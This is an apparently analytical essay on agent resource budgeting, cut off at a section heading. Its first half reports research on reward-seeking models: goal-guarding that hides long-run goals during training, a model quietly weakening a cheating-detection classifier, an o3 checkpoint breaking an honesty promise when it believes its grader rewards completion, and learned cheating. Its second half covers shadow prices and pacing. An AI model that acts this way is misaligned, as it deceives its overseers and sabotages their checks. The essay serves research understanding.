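Evolutionary biology has a formula for traits that spread without being the object of selection, the Price equation. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, recover it for reinforcement learning on language models. In its simplest form, for an update that raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage,

change in the average of z ≈ η × Cov(z, A).

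Here z is the amount of some trait in an attempt, A is the attempt's advantage, η is the size of the training step, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with more of the trait tend to score better. When the researchers trained language models with GRPO, the Price equation's estimates closely tracked the changes they sampled.

Suppose that half of an agent's attempts repeat the full test suite before finishing, and that these succeed 80% of the time while the others succeed 70% of the time. The covariance between repeating the tests and succeeding is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025, so training makes repetition more common, however much computing time it uses. This can happen even if repeating the tests doesn't help. For example, the attempts that repeat the tests may also be the ones that read the bug report carefully, and the careful reading may be why they succeed more often.

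How often an agent shows a habit before training also matters, because training can only reinforce what the agent tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined games in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions in the models' original training text, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the models' initial preference. By the same logic, an agent that rarely meets a task where fewer searches would work better may become more likely to keep searching at its old rate.

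Whether a habit carries over to real work is less clear. In one run of the key-and-hammer games, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that traits they trained on purpose transferred widely. Training on realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training domains, and the gains held under adversarial pressure. Thrift that a model picked up by accident may transfer less well than a trait its developers deliberately rewarded in many settings.

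Cheating, on the other hand, seems to stay mostly in situations like those where it was learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It misbehaved on those tests only when a grader was plainly visible and it was told in a prompt that it would be graded.

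The same article describes a theory from the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that would fit both results. It holds that reflexes, which a model produces without deliberating, carry over from training to ordinary use, while multi-step pursuit of a goal does not. If so, padded answers and redundant tool calls should persist in deployment, and elaborate saving or stockpiling for a score should appear mainly where the agent infers that it is being scored. Nostalgebraist's evidence comes from everyday use of two models, so the theory is a reasonable guess about habits but a weaker one about long-run goals, which a few weeks of ordinary use might never reveal.

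### On-episode and beyond-episode reward-seekers

The most developed argument about learned time span concerns *reward-seekers*, models that choose actions because they believe those actions will be rewarded. An *on-episode* reward-seeker wants reward only for the current episode, while a *beyond-episode* reward-seeker wants it for some larger "self", such as every copy that runs on the same weights. If copies shared a search account, an on-episode seeker would spend the last credit on a slightly better answer, but a beyond-episode seeker would leave it for another copy that could earn more reward with it.

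A 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, discusses which kind training is likely to produce. Its argument starts before reinforcement learning, when models learn from text that usually treats an AI as a single individual with a model's name. Developers then train a consistent character into all copies. When a model first starts to reason about reward, it might therefore take the "self" whose reward it pursues to be the weights, or even all models called Claude.

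Early dispositions could plausibly last. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the starting point of reinforcement learning affects which patterns become dominant. A motive that already drives many attempts has more chances to be reinforced than a rare one.

But there is little direct evidence for a broad sense of self. The LessWrong post cites a transcript in which a model built to exhibit reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) had to write instructions for a classifier that detects such cheating. The model quietly weakened the instructions, although nobody would apply the classifier to that episode. A model with a general habit of sabotaging oversight would do the same even if it didn't care about other copies' rewards. The post also mentions contrary evidence that Claude 4.6 Opus sometimes expresses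 concern about the end of a conversation, as if it identified with that single instance. Even a model with a broad sense of self might care about every copy running now but not about anything that happens later.

Isolated episodes select only weakly against beyond-episode motives. To see this in the covariance formula, let z be 1 when a beyond-episode motive drives an attempt and 0 otherwise. If nothing the agent does can reach another episode, the motive rarely changes its behavior, so attempts with and without the motive score about the same and the covariance is close to zero. Training then barely changes how common the motive is. The motive can therefore survive training, but this doesn't mean it will be common. Training also puts a small pressure against it, because an agent that uses some of its reasoning on matters outside the episode has less left for the task.

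According to the post, selection against beyond-episode motives is likely to be stronger when episodes interact. One example is confession training, in which a model first does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for an honest account of what it did. An on-episode seeker confesses to cheating because confessing earns reward. A beyond-episode seeker might hide the cheating so that developers don't fix the loophole, and would then lose the reward for confessing. Another example is a team of agents with separate rewards for their parts of one codebase, where an agent that helps another gives up some of its own reward.

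This step depends on how rewards are assigned, and a different assignment can reverse it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes defining an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, which may not match a single transcript. If the team members in the codebase example all receive the project's overall score, their transcripts form one episode and helping is rewarded. If an outer loop compares agents on later results, it can select agents that act to improve their own future results, as happened in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Interaction therefore selects against long-run motives only where an action can affect another episode and its reward doesn't include that effect. Suppose such a motive drives 10% of attempts and lowers their chance of success by 0.05, because the agent leaves credit for others. The covariance between the motive and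 success is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.05) = −0.0045, so the motive becomes less common. If the same attempts also received credit for a gain of more than 0.05 elsewhere, the motive would spread.

A capable agent might also foresee the pressure and avoid it. It would behave in training like an on-episode seeker, because acting on its long-run goal would lead training to remove that goal. The post calls this *goal-guarding*. The agent would then mostly avoid the penalty, and it would not visibly save or gather resources during training.

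Reward-seekers that care about reward beyond the episode may not keep that aim through training. They want nearly the same thing as on-episode seekers, so a small change to the model's idea of itself may be enough to turn one into the other. They can also act on the aim in almost any task where copies interact, by helping another copy, and they lose reward each time they do. A model with some exotic long-term aim would have no chance to pursue it in training, so it would lose less reward this way. However, developers who discard models after seeing them misbehave may be left with the ones that hide it. Because the two motives are so similar, an on-episode seeker could also become a beyond-episode one, and after deployment this might happen gradually through notes that instances leave for one another.

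For near-future deployments, the post tentatively estimates 55% for on-episode seekers, 20% for beyond-episode seekers that don't guard their goals and 25% for those that do. These figures cover only reward-seekers and don't include the probability that a model is a reward-seeker in the first place, so they don't imply a 45% chance that an agent plans its consumption across tasks. The 25% also seems high given two of the post's reasons for favouring on-episode seekers, namely that near-future models won't guard goals very well and that some interaction between episodes is likely. That estimate has to rest largely on developers' choices among models and on drift after training, and the post offers no measurements of either.

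The learned span can also be shorter than an episode. Redwood Research describes a *return-on-the-action* seeker, which cares only about the rewards that follow the action it is taking:

G(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With a single reward at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models, this agent behaves like an on-episode seeker. With charges at each step and γ = 0.9, it would treat a charge ten steps away as about a third of its true size, so it could overuse resources within a single task.

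### What the o3 checkpoints revealed

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) provided the first measurement to compare with these arguments. It examined how far checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 followed their *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work. The checkpoints came from a run that trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

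Ordinary behaviour can't answer this, because a model that wants to help the user and a model that wants a high score act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They also described the mirror image of that world.
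2. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. None of them depicted an AI acting on the preference, so the model had nothing to imitate.
3. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on the first world's documents and another copy on the mirror image, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.
4. They compared how often the two copies used a given style.

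If R is the share of solutions in that style, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader for, other against) − logit R(grader against, other for),

where logit R = ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive Δ means that the model sided with the grader. The logit allows comparison between styles that start out rare and styles that start out common.

The two authorities had to have opposed preferences because, in early trials with one authority at a time, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

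Across 14 coding evaluations and three questions of style, o3's average gap in favour of the grader trended upwards during the run. Gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed flat or changed less. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The corresponding rates for an earlier checkpoint were 40% and 24%. The difference between the two conditions therefore grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds.

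The 87% figure was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had read any documents. Most of the checkpoint's gap between the two conditions therefore came from the other condition, in which believing that honesty scores well made the model much more honest.

This suggests that an agent's resource use may depend on what it believes its grader scores. A model like the late checkpoint might use few tokens when it believes the grader penalizes token use, but many on the same task when it believes only success matters, even if the user has asked it to use few. This is an extrapolation, because Højmark and colleagues tested code style and honesty and limit their claims to the settings they measured.

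The experiment provides very little evidence about time span. In both kinds of test, the grader's preference applied to the task at hand, so an on-episode seeker and a beyond-episode seeker would both follow it. The researchers' definition also deliberately covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something later. To tell the two kinds of seeker apart, the same method would need a test in which their goals conflict. One copy of the model could learn that graders score each task alone, and the other that they score the week's total. Both could then face a task where leaving credit unspent lowers today's score.

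The result may also be particular to o3's training. On 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. One failure on a different model doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence against assuming that such training automatically produces reward-seeking. The model may also have failed to absorb the documents, in which case it would behave just like a model that doesn't try to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues found that recall of the implanted beliefs stayed low in some environments.

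Bronson Schoen, one of the study's co-authors, says that o3 was almost certainly not trained alongside other agents, but that newer models presumably are. Schoen also thinks that some of the models' behaviour in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked a company that hosts AI models, did not fit a lone agent pursuing reward on its own episode. If training now links agents' episodes more often, the scope of what they pursue could have become broader or narrower, depending on how developers divided the rewards.

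### Varied training and the span of a goal

*Physics of RL*, a toy model from earlier in 2026, suggests that more training could make a model attend to its grader because training environments vary. A trick that works in one environment is reinforced only there, but working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly all of them. With 100 equally common environments, the local trick is useful in 1% of episodes, while the general strategy can be reinforced in every one.

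In *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when starting probability and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in starting probability therefore requires multiplying diversity by roughly the same factor.

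Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

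Neither piece of work establishes how far ahead an agent with such a strategy would plan. Seeking reward within the episode and seeking it beyond the episode both apply in every environment, so varied training environments favour both over tricks that work only in particular environments, without favouring one over the other. If most of the environments penalised resource use, variety could also favour a general habit of using few resources, which wouldn't require the agent to consider reward or later tasks.

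Apollo Research's framework could help compare these possibilities, but it needs a measurable trait. Tokens and unspent credit are easy to count. It is much harder to label the attempts in which the agent saved resources because it cared about a later episode. Without those labels, the pressure on the motive remains unknown, even when the pressure on the behaviour is clear.

### One saving, several causes

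Suppose the research agent ends Monday with 40 of its 100 search credits unspent, having skipped a few searches that would have improved its answers. Monday's log is compatible with three explanations: the agent followed an instruction to make the credits last all week, it has a habit of searching little, or it wants later questions to go well.

An on-episode reward-seeker could leave the same log if it treated the whole week as one episode. Redwood Research considers it ambiguous how reward-seekers would behave in deployment, since there may be no reward there, but thinks they could plausibly act as if they were still in training. The agent's belief about the length of its episode would then affect how it spreads its resource use over time. Two agents with identical goals could budget differently because one treats each question as an episode and the other treats the whole contract as one.

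An agent may save because of an instruction, a habit or a long-run goal, and each cause predicts a different response when conditions change. Saving that comes from an instruction should stop when the operator withdraws the instruction. Saving out of habit should continue even when unused credit expires every night. Saving for a long-run goal should increase when harder questions are due on Friday. These signs can mislead. An agent with a long-run goal may obey a budget instruction because obedience keeps it in use, and an agent that learned the habit on tasks that displayed a balance may save whenever it sees one, including a balance that expires at midnight.

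Reading the agent's reasoning is of limited help in making this prediction. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, when reasoning about reward, made several layers of guesses about what its testers wanted it to think, in a style that "permits nearly any interpretation". Højmark and colleagues also found models that recognised a choice between grader and user as a test and answered accordingly.

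The reason an agent saves credit may hardly affect next week's bill, provided the work stays the same. It matters a great deal when the operator changes the agent's setup. If the operator raises the limit, an agent that saves out of habit leaves useful credit unspent. If the operator removes the instruction to save, an agent that was following it starts spending. If the operator adds memory that lasts between tasks, an agent with a goal of its own has more to plan with, whether or not the operator wants it to plan.

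## Setting a price so that separate tasks share one budget

An agent that optimizes only for its current task can still use a shared budget sensibly across many tasks if it is charged the right price for the resources it uses. Deriving this price, called the shadow price, takes a few lines of algebra. Keeping it correct is harder when nobody knows which tasks will arrive or how much of the budget they will need.

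### From one budget to separate rewards

Write r(k) for the value of what the agent achieves on task k and c(k) for the units it uses. With K tasks and a budget of B units, the aim is to

maximise E[r(1) + … + r(K)], subject to E[c(1) + … + c(K)] ≤ B.

This version limits only expected spending. Now pick a price λ of zero or more, charge λ for every unit over the budget and refund λ for every unit under it. The result is the *Lagrangian*, a standard tool for optimisation under limits:

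L(λ) = E[r(1) + … + r(K)] − λ × (E[c(1) + … + c(K)] − B).

The same terms in a different order are

L(λ) = E[r(1) − λc(1)] + … + E[r(K) − λc(K)] + λB.

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, and each of the others concerns a single task, so the agent can maximise the whole sum by maximising r − λc on each task separately. It does not need to remember earlier tasks or see how much of the budget remains. This separation requires that choices on one task do not change the possible values and costs of the others, which is false for a renewable stock.

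The algebra also gives a test of whether a price is right. For any plan that keeps to the budget, the bracket after λ is zero or negative, so L is at least the plan's value. Therefore, no such plan can have a value above the maximum of L. If the agent's separate choices spend exactly B, the bracket is zero and their value equals that maximum, so no other plan within the budget can beat them.

*The Parity Ray Regularizer for Pacing in Auction Markets* (2021) describes an advertising bidder with perfect foresight who ranks items by value per dollar and buys from the top of the list down until the money runs out. The shadow price is the value per dollar at the point where the buying stops.

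### One hundred tasks and 600 units

Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, alternately easy and hard, with 600 units to spend. Low effort costs 2 units and succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. High effort costs 10 units and succeeds on 90% and 70%. Three ways of controlling the agent give very different results:

| Rule | Tasks attempted | Units spent | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
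| No charge for cost | 60 | 600 | 48 |
| Cap of 6 units per task | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Price of 0.03 per unit | 100 | 600 | 75 |

Without a charge, the agent always uses high effort and runs out of units after 60 tasks. The cap divides the budget equally among tasks, but 6 units aren't enough for high effort, so the agent uses low effort on every task and leaves 400 units unused.

At a price of 0.03, low effort on an easy task is worth 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 and high effort is worth 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. On a hard task, low effort is worth 0.14 and high effort 0.40. The agent therefore uses low effort on easy tasks and high effort on hard ones, which takes 100 + 500 = 600 units. This plan is optimal because it reaches the ceiling of 50 × 0.74 + 50 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 600 = 75.

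Any price between 0.0125 and 0.0625 produces the same behaviour, so the price can be wrong by a factor of several without harm. Eight extra units would allow high effort on one more easy task, a gain of 0.1 successes, or 0.0125 per unit. Eight fewer units would rule out high effort on one hard task, a loss of 0.5 successes, or 0.0625 per unit. The width of the range depends on how much the tasks differ, and it would be much narrower if difficulty varied smoothly.

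### Charging the price in training

The direct way to apply the price is to subtract λc from each training episode's return. The policy-gradient update then accounts for this penalty within each episode, so the trainer needs no cross-episode term.

However, the usual form of GRPO can distort the effect of the price. Suppose two attempts at an easy task both succeed, one using 2 units and the other 10. Their returns are 1 − 2λ and 1 − 10λ, which lie 4λ above and below their mean. The standard deviation is also 4λ, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any positive λ. When every attempt in a group succeeds, training therefore favours lower use as strongly under a tiny price as under a large one. On easy tasks, where such groups are common, the agent may learn to save more than the price warrants. Dr. GRPO omits the division, which leaves the advantages at 4λ and −4λ.

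An agent trained at one price also learns behavior suited to that price. If the budget changes, the developer has to retrain the agent, unless it was trained from the start on varying prices that it could see. Another option is to leave the agent as it is and have a separate program use the price to choose how much effort each task gets. Much of the recent work on language models takes this approach.

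### Finding the price for a batch of questions

When all the tasks are known in advance, a program can find the price by trial and error. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, did this for models that answer a question several times and take a majority vote. They collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition mathematics questions and estimated the accuracy of a majority vote over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 answers. They then searched for the price at which the total number of answers, with the best number chosen for each question, met the budget.

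As the price λ rises, the advantage of using more votes on a question steadily falls, so a question can only move to fewer votes. Because a higher price never increases the total number of votes, the program can find the right price quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. Real questions don't come with 48 trial answers, so the researchers also trained a small classifier to predict the best number of votes from features such as the question's length.

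With an average budget of two answers per question, DeepSeek-V3 scored 56.2% under the classifier's allocation, 57.1% under the ideal allocation, and 51.7% when every question got two answers. The uniform rule is a weak baseline because two votes are no better than one when they disagree, so the size of the gain is less informative than the pattern of allocation. The ideal allocation gave one answer each to easy and hopeless questions and concentrated the rest on questions of middling difficulty.

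The priced solution is not always exactly optimal when effort comes in steps, although Zhai and colleagues also claim that it is. For a single hard task from the example above, a budget of 6 units covers only low effort, which is worth 0.20, but the lowest ceiling that any price gives is 0.45. With one shared budget, this gap never exceeds the gain from upgrading one task, so it hardly matters across hundreds of tasks.

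Hopeless questions deserve particular attention, because equal shares waste the most on them. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found that accuracy as a function of answer length tends to be S-shaped. Below some threshold extra tokens achieve almost nothing, then accuracy rises quickly, and then it levels off. They model the usefulness of t tokens as zero up to a threshold τ and as

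α(t − τ) × e^(−β(t − τ))

beyond it, where α sets how steeply usefulness rises and β how soon it fades.

With such a curve, the program must check that a question is worth starting, because the tokens below the threshold use as much of the budget as any others. Stopping when the next token is worth no more than its price isn't enough. The paper's system, CLEAR, predicts τ for each question, finds one price for the whole batch and gives no tokens to questions whose total value is less than the total price of their tokens.

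On mixtures of 500 mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter model achieved these accuracies, in per cent, at two average budgets:

| Mixture | Equal shares, 256 tokens | CLEAR, 256 tokens | Equal shares, 2,048 tokens | CLEAR, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.0 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
| Mostly easy | 9.0 | 33.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Mostly hard | 1.0 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 |

The gain almost disappears when tokens are plentiful, because the shadow price is then close to zero. The gain also does not depend much on an exact price. A simple rule that admitted the questions with the shortest predicted answers until the budget was full scored 14.2% on the balanced mixture at 256 tokens. A rule that gave every question a share of the budget proportional to its predicted length, and abandoned none, scored only 0.6%. Most of the benefit evidently came from giving up on some questions.

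If r is 1 for every success, a tight budget will lead the program to systematically abandon hard tasks, including any that matter more than others. An operator who wants the important ones done has to give them a higher r before setting the price.

### Updating the price as tasks arrive

A price that suits one mixture of tasks can fail badly on another. Suppose all 100 tasks are hard and the price stays at 0.03. High effort is still worth more than low effort on each task, so the agent tries to spend 1,000 units. A hard cap of 600 units would stop it after 60 tasks, with about 42 successes.

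The usual remedy is to adjust the price after every task:

λ(k+1) = max(0, λ(k) + η × (c(k) − B/K)).

B/K is the even share of the budget, here 6 units, and η is a step size. The price rises after a task that uses more than this share and falls after one that uses less, but never below zero.

With η = 0.001 and a starting price of 0.03, each high effort raises the price by 0.004. After nine hard tasks the price reaches 0.066, above the 0.0625 at which high effort stops being worthwhile, so the agent uses low effort on the tenth. The price then drops to 0.062, and the agent uses high effort again. It continues to alternate between low and high effort, and would use 632 units over 100 tasks.

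The excess of 32 units can be predicted. Adding up the updates shows that total overspending is at most

[λ(K+1) − λ(1)] / η,

which here is (0.062 − 0.030) / 0.001 = 32. The agent overspends while the price is climbing to its proper level. A better starting price would remove the excess, but nobody can count on having one, so the operator still needs a hard stop. With a stop at 600 units, the agent attempts 94 tasks and expects 44.3 successes. The best possible plan, with high effort on half the tasks, expects 45.

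A larger step also shortens the time the price takes to rise. With η = 0.01 the agent alternates from the first task and spends exactly 600 units. But a price that moves this quickly changes too much in response to ordinary variation. Suppose the 50 easy and 50 hard tasks from before arrive in the repeating order easy, easy, hard, hard. After one easy task the price falls to zero, so the agent wastes a high effort on the next. After two high-effort tasks, the price is so high that the agent makes a low effort on a hard task. It still spends 600 units, but the expected number of successes is 65, compared with 75 when η = 0.001.

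### Pacing in auctions and the order of tasks

Advertisers have used rules like this for years. An advertiser with a monthly budget enters many small auctions, and if it bids full value until the money runs out, it misses all the auctions late in the month. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) describes the standard solution, which is to multiply every bid by a *pacing multiplier* between 0 and 1. The best multiplier makes the budget run out exactly at the end of the period, unless the bidder could afford to bid full value throughout.

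The multiplier is another form of shadow price. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Suppose each dollar spent carries an extra charge of μ. An item of value v is then worth buying at price p only if v ≥ (1 + μ)p, so the bidder should bid v/(1 + μ). The algorithm in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) spreads a budget B over T auctions, with a target of B/T per auction. It starts with μ at zero and, after each auction, adjusts μ in proportion to the gap between actual and target spending.

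Pacing can also fail by spending too little. According to *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (2022), it should keep the budget from running out early and use all of it by the planned end. Auction designers still add a hard limit on bids. The bidders in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) never bid more than the money they have left, so they cannot overspend even if the multiplier is wrong.

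Pacing works best when the future resembles the past. Suppose the 50 easy tasks come before the 50 hard ones, with η = 0.001 and a starting price of 0.03. The agent spends little at first, so the price falls, and from the sixth task onwards it uses high effort on every other easy task. By the halfway point it has spent 284 units, compared with 100 under the best plan. With a hard stop at 600, it ends with about 65 successes instead of 75, although the tasks are the same as in the alternating case.

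In general, no rule can avoid such losses on every sequence, because of what researchers call the "spend-or-save" dilemma. An agent might face 100 tasks with enough money for only 50. Each of the first 50 is worth 0.5, and the last 50 are either all worth 1 or all worthless. Compared with the best possible total, an agent that spends everything early loses 25 if the later tasks are valuable, and one that saves everything loses 25 if they are worthless. Splitting the money equally loses 12.5 either way, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

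Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, worked out when a learner can do better. They measure *regret*, the shortfall from the best of a fixed set of F reference strategies. Their bounds depend on D, the largest gap at any time between a reference strategy's cumulative spending and a planned schedule. If the learner sees the value and cost of each option before choosing, and can take a fraction of an option, its regret grows at most in proportion to D × √(log F). If it learns the values and costs only after choosing, the bound becomes (D + √T) × √(log F), where T is the number of rounds. Apart from constant factors, no algorithm can improve on either bound.

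Their simplest case resembles the alternating tasks. Red and blue balls arrive in turn, each with its own value, and the learner may pick up half of them. The goal is to collect nearly as much value as taking all the red balls or all the blue ones would. Cumulative budget use on either colour stays close to an even pace, and the regret stays below a constant however long the sequence is.

In the 100-task example, spending under the best plan stays within 4 units of an even pace when easy and hard tasks alternate. When all the easy tasks come first, the best plan has spent 200 units less than an even pace by the halfway point. Braverman and colleagues allow any planned spending schedule, so an operator who expects the hard work late in the month can plan for it. If the update compares spending with a schedule of 2 units per task in the first half and 10 in the second, instead of 6 throughout,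 the price stays at 0.03 and the agent gets its 75 successes. The workload forecast then matters more than the details of the update.

Pacing can also go wrong when somebody else responds to it. In a second-price auction, the learning bidder in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) finds the best multiplier if its rival's bids follow a fixed pattern, but may not if the rival adapts to its behaviour. Something similar could happen to an agent that buys services from sellers who can see how its willingness to pay changes during the month.

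### Learning with one budget for all episodes

So far the agent has known the cost and success rate of each option. A learning agent has to discover them, and its experiments use up the same budget. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, gave the first guarantees for this problem with episodes of several steps. Their method repeats three steps:

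1. From all past episodes, estimate the rewards, the resource use and the effects of each action. For actions the learner has rarely tried, raise the estimated reward and lower the estimated cost, so that it has a reason to try them.
2. Find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose expected use per episode is at most (1 − ε)B/K.
3. Run that policy for one episode and add the results to the data.

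The factor 1 − ε keeps part of the budget in reserve because the estimates of resource use are deliberately low and actual use varies. The learner may also skip an episode, which uses none of the budget and earns no reward.

Let R be a bound on the total learning error over K episodes, and let ε = R/B. If B is larger than R, then with high probability the learner never exceeds the budget, and its average shortfall per episode is at most 2HR/B, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The shortfall is measured against the best policy that keeps to the budget on average, which does at least as well as any policy that keeps to it with certainty.

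Since R grows roughly as √K, the budget has to grow faster than √K for the average shortfall to disappear. A budget with a fixed amount per task meets this condition because it grows in proportion to K. Earlier theory mostly treated learning as one uninterrupted run. In *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (2019), for example, the process ends as soon as any resource runs out. Brantley and colleagues compare their result with one of this kind that needed a budget of order K^(2/3), but the comparison is loose because the two settings differ.

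The result is less practical than its growth rate suggests. R also contains the factor H^2.5 × S × √A, where S is the number of possible states and A the number of actions. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, that factor is about 790. Over 10,000 episodes R is then about 79,000, even ignoring the logarithms and setting an unspecified constant to 1. But each step uses at most 1 unit, so the learner could never use more than 50,000, and the guarantee doesn't apply. A language-model agent has far too many states for the method to be usable. The experiments used two small grid worlds and tested limits on average use, not the hard budget.

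The reserve does carry over. In the 100-task example, planning for 570 units instead of 600 means using high effort on about four fewer hard tasks, which results in about 1.9 fewer successes. That is a modest loss to accept if actual resource use is uncertain.

*Online Resource Allocation in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Lee, Overman and Lee, 2023) combines learning with a moving price. In each episode, the agent follows the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus λ times estimated resource use. The algorithm then updates λ with the same rule as above, but uses the policy's estimated resource use instead of the actual amount. The agent stops when less than 1 unit of the budget remains, and because no step can use more than 1 unit, it never exceeds the budget. Regret again grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes.

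Their analysis also suggests a step size, η. For the 100-task example, with costs rescaled so that the largest is 1, η is about 0.0017, close to the 0.001 used above. In a simulated inventory problem with 30 episodes, the method earned more than a standard ordering rule. Lee and colleagues say they expected this because the standard rule ignores which customers pay more.

A budget that resets with each episode poses a different problem from one shared across episodes, though papers use the word "knapsack" for both. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where an episode ends when the agent exhausts its budget, and the next begins with a full one. The best action then depends on how much of the budget is left, so the policy must take that amount as an input, which an agent facing a fixed price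 does not need.

Limits that reset each episode also prevent an agent from saving budget in one episode to spend in another. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) make this point about a minimum level of performance in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*. A learner that has to meet the minimum only in total can perform well early on and use the surplus for risky experiments later, which isn't possible if it has to meet the minimum in every episode. They prefer the per-episode requirement for cases like a robot learning to walk, where a good average doesn't make up for one bad fall. For money and tokens, where only the sum matters, a per-episode limit mostly wastes budget.

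### When the charge is unknown until afterwards

A bidder can limit what it pays by limiting its bid, but someone who calls a language model usually learns the charge only when the answer is complete, and one very long answer can use up the remaining budget. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that sends each incoming task to one of several models and may retry after a failure. The program stops after the first call whose charge reaches or exceeds the remaining budget.

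Their program, ADP-HT, scores each model by its estimated chance of success minus a price times its cost, with two changes to the scheme described so far. It replaces expected cost with a cautious estimate, by dividing possible answer lengths into bands and charging for a length that the answer is unlikely to exceed. It also bases the allowance for each task on the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining tasks, so past overspending lowers the allowance for later tasks. After each call, the price rises by a percentage if the actual charge was above the allowance and falls by a percentage if it was below. A slower adjustment follows the average of recent charges. The program uses the allowance only as a reference, because a strict cap would waste whatever the cheap tasks left unused.

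At the tightest budgets tested, ADP-HT solved an average of 216 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and 85 questions from the science benchmark GPQA, in both cases more than twice as many as the best of the other methods. It also solved 682 programming problems for $0.81, while a commercial router solved 623 for $22.86. The $0.81 covers only the test phase, not the warm-up calls from which ADP-HT learned. On a public routing benchmark, ADP-HT came first at ten of fourteen budgets, including all eight tight ones, so its advantage was again largest at tight budgets.

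However, caution about long answers isn't always right. Suppose one model always uses 2 units per call, while another uses 1 unit in 99% of calls and 101 units in the rest. Both use 2 units on average and succeed equally often, so a price on expected use treats them alike. With 50 units and 25 tasks left, the predictable model serves all 25 tasks, while the risky one serves about 22 on average because a 101-unit call ends the service. With 50 tasks left instead, the predictable model still serves only 25, but the risky one serves about 39. Qin and colleagues found the same reversal in a simplified version of their problem. With the budget fixed, increasing the number of remaining tasks could move the best first choice from the risky model to the predictable one and back again.

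An operator who can't tolerate any overspending could use Lee and colleagues' stopping rule, which refuses a new call once the remaining budget is smaller than the largest possible charge. With language models, this rule can leave a large reserve unspent. Qin and colleagues give the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, which allows answers of up to 128,000 tokens, far more than most tasks need. A lower limit on answer length reduces the reserve but cuts off the few long answers that would have been worth their price.

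## Training an agent to work within a stated budget

One of the two main designs gives the agent a limit for each task, shows it at every step how much remains, and rewards it for succeeding before the limit runs out. The other penalizes the agent for each use of a resource, so the agent doesn't need to know how much of the budget is left. A limit is usually easier for operators to set than a penalty, because most can say how many searches they would tolerate on a task, but few can say what one more search is worth to them.

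In *AdaTurn*, a paper on agents that inspect images over many turns, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that existing methods train the agent as if its budget were hidden. This causes problems when the actual budget allows fewer turns than the agent would usually take.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

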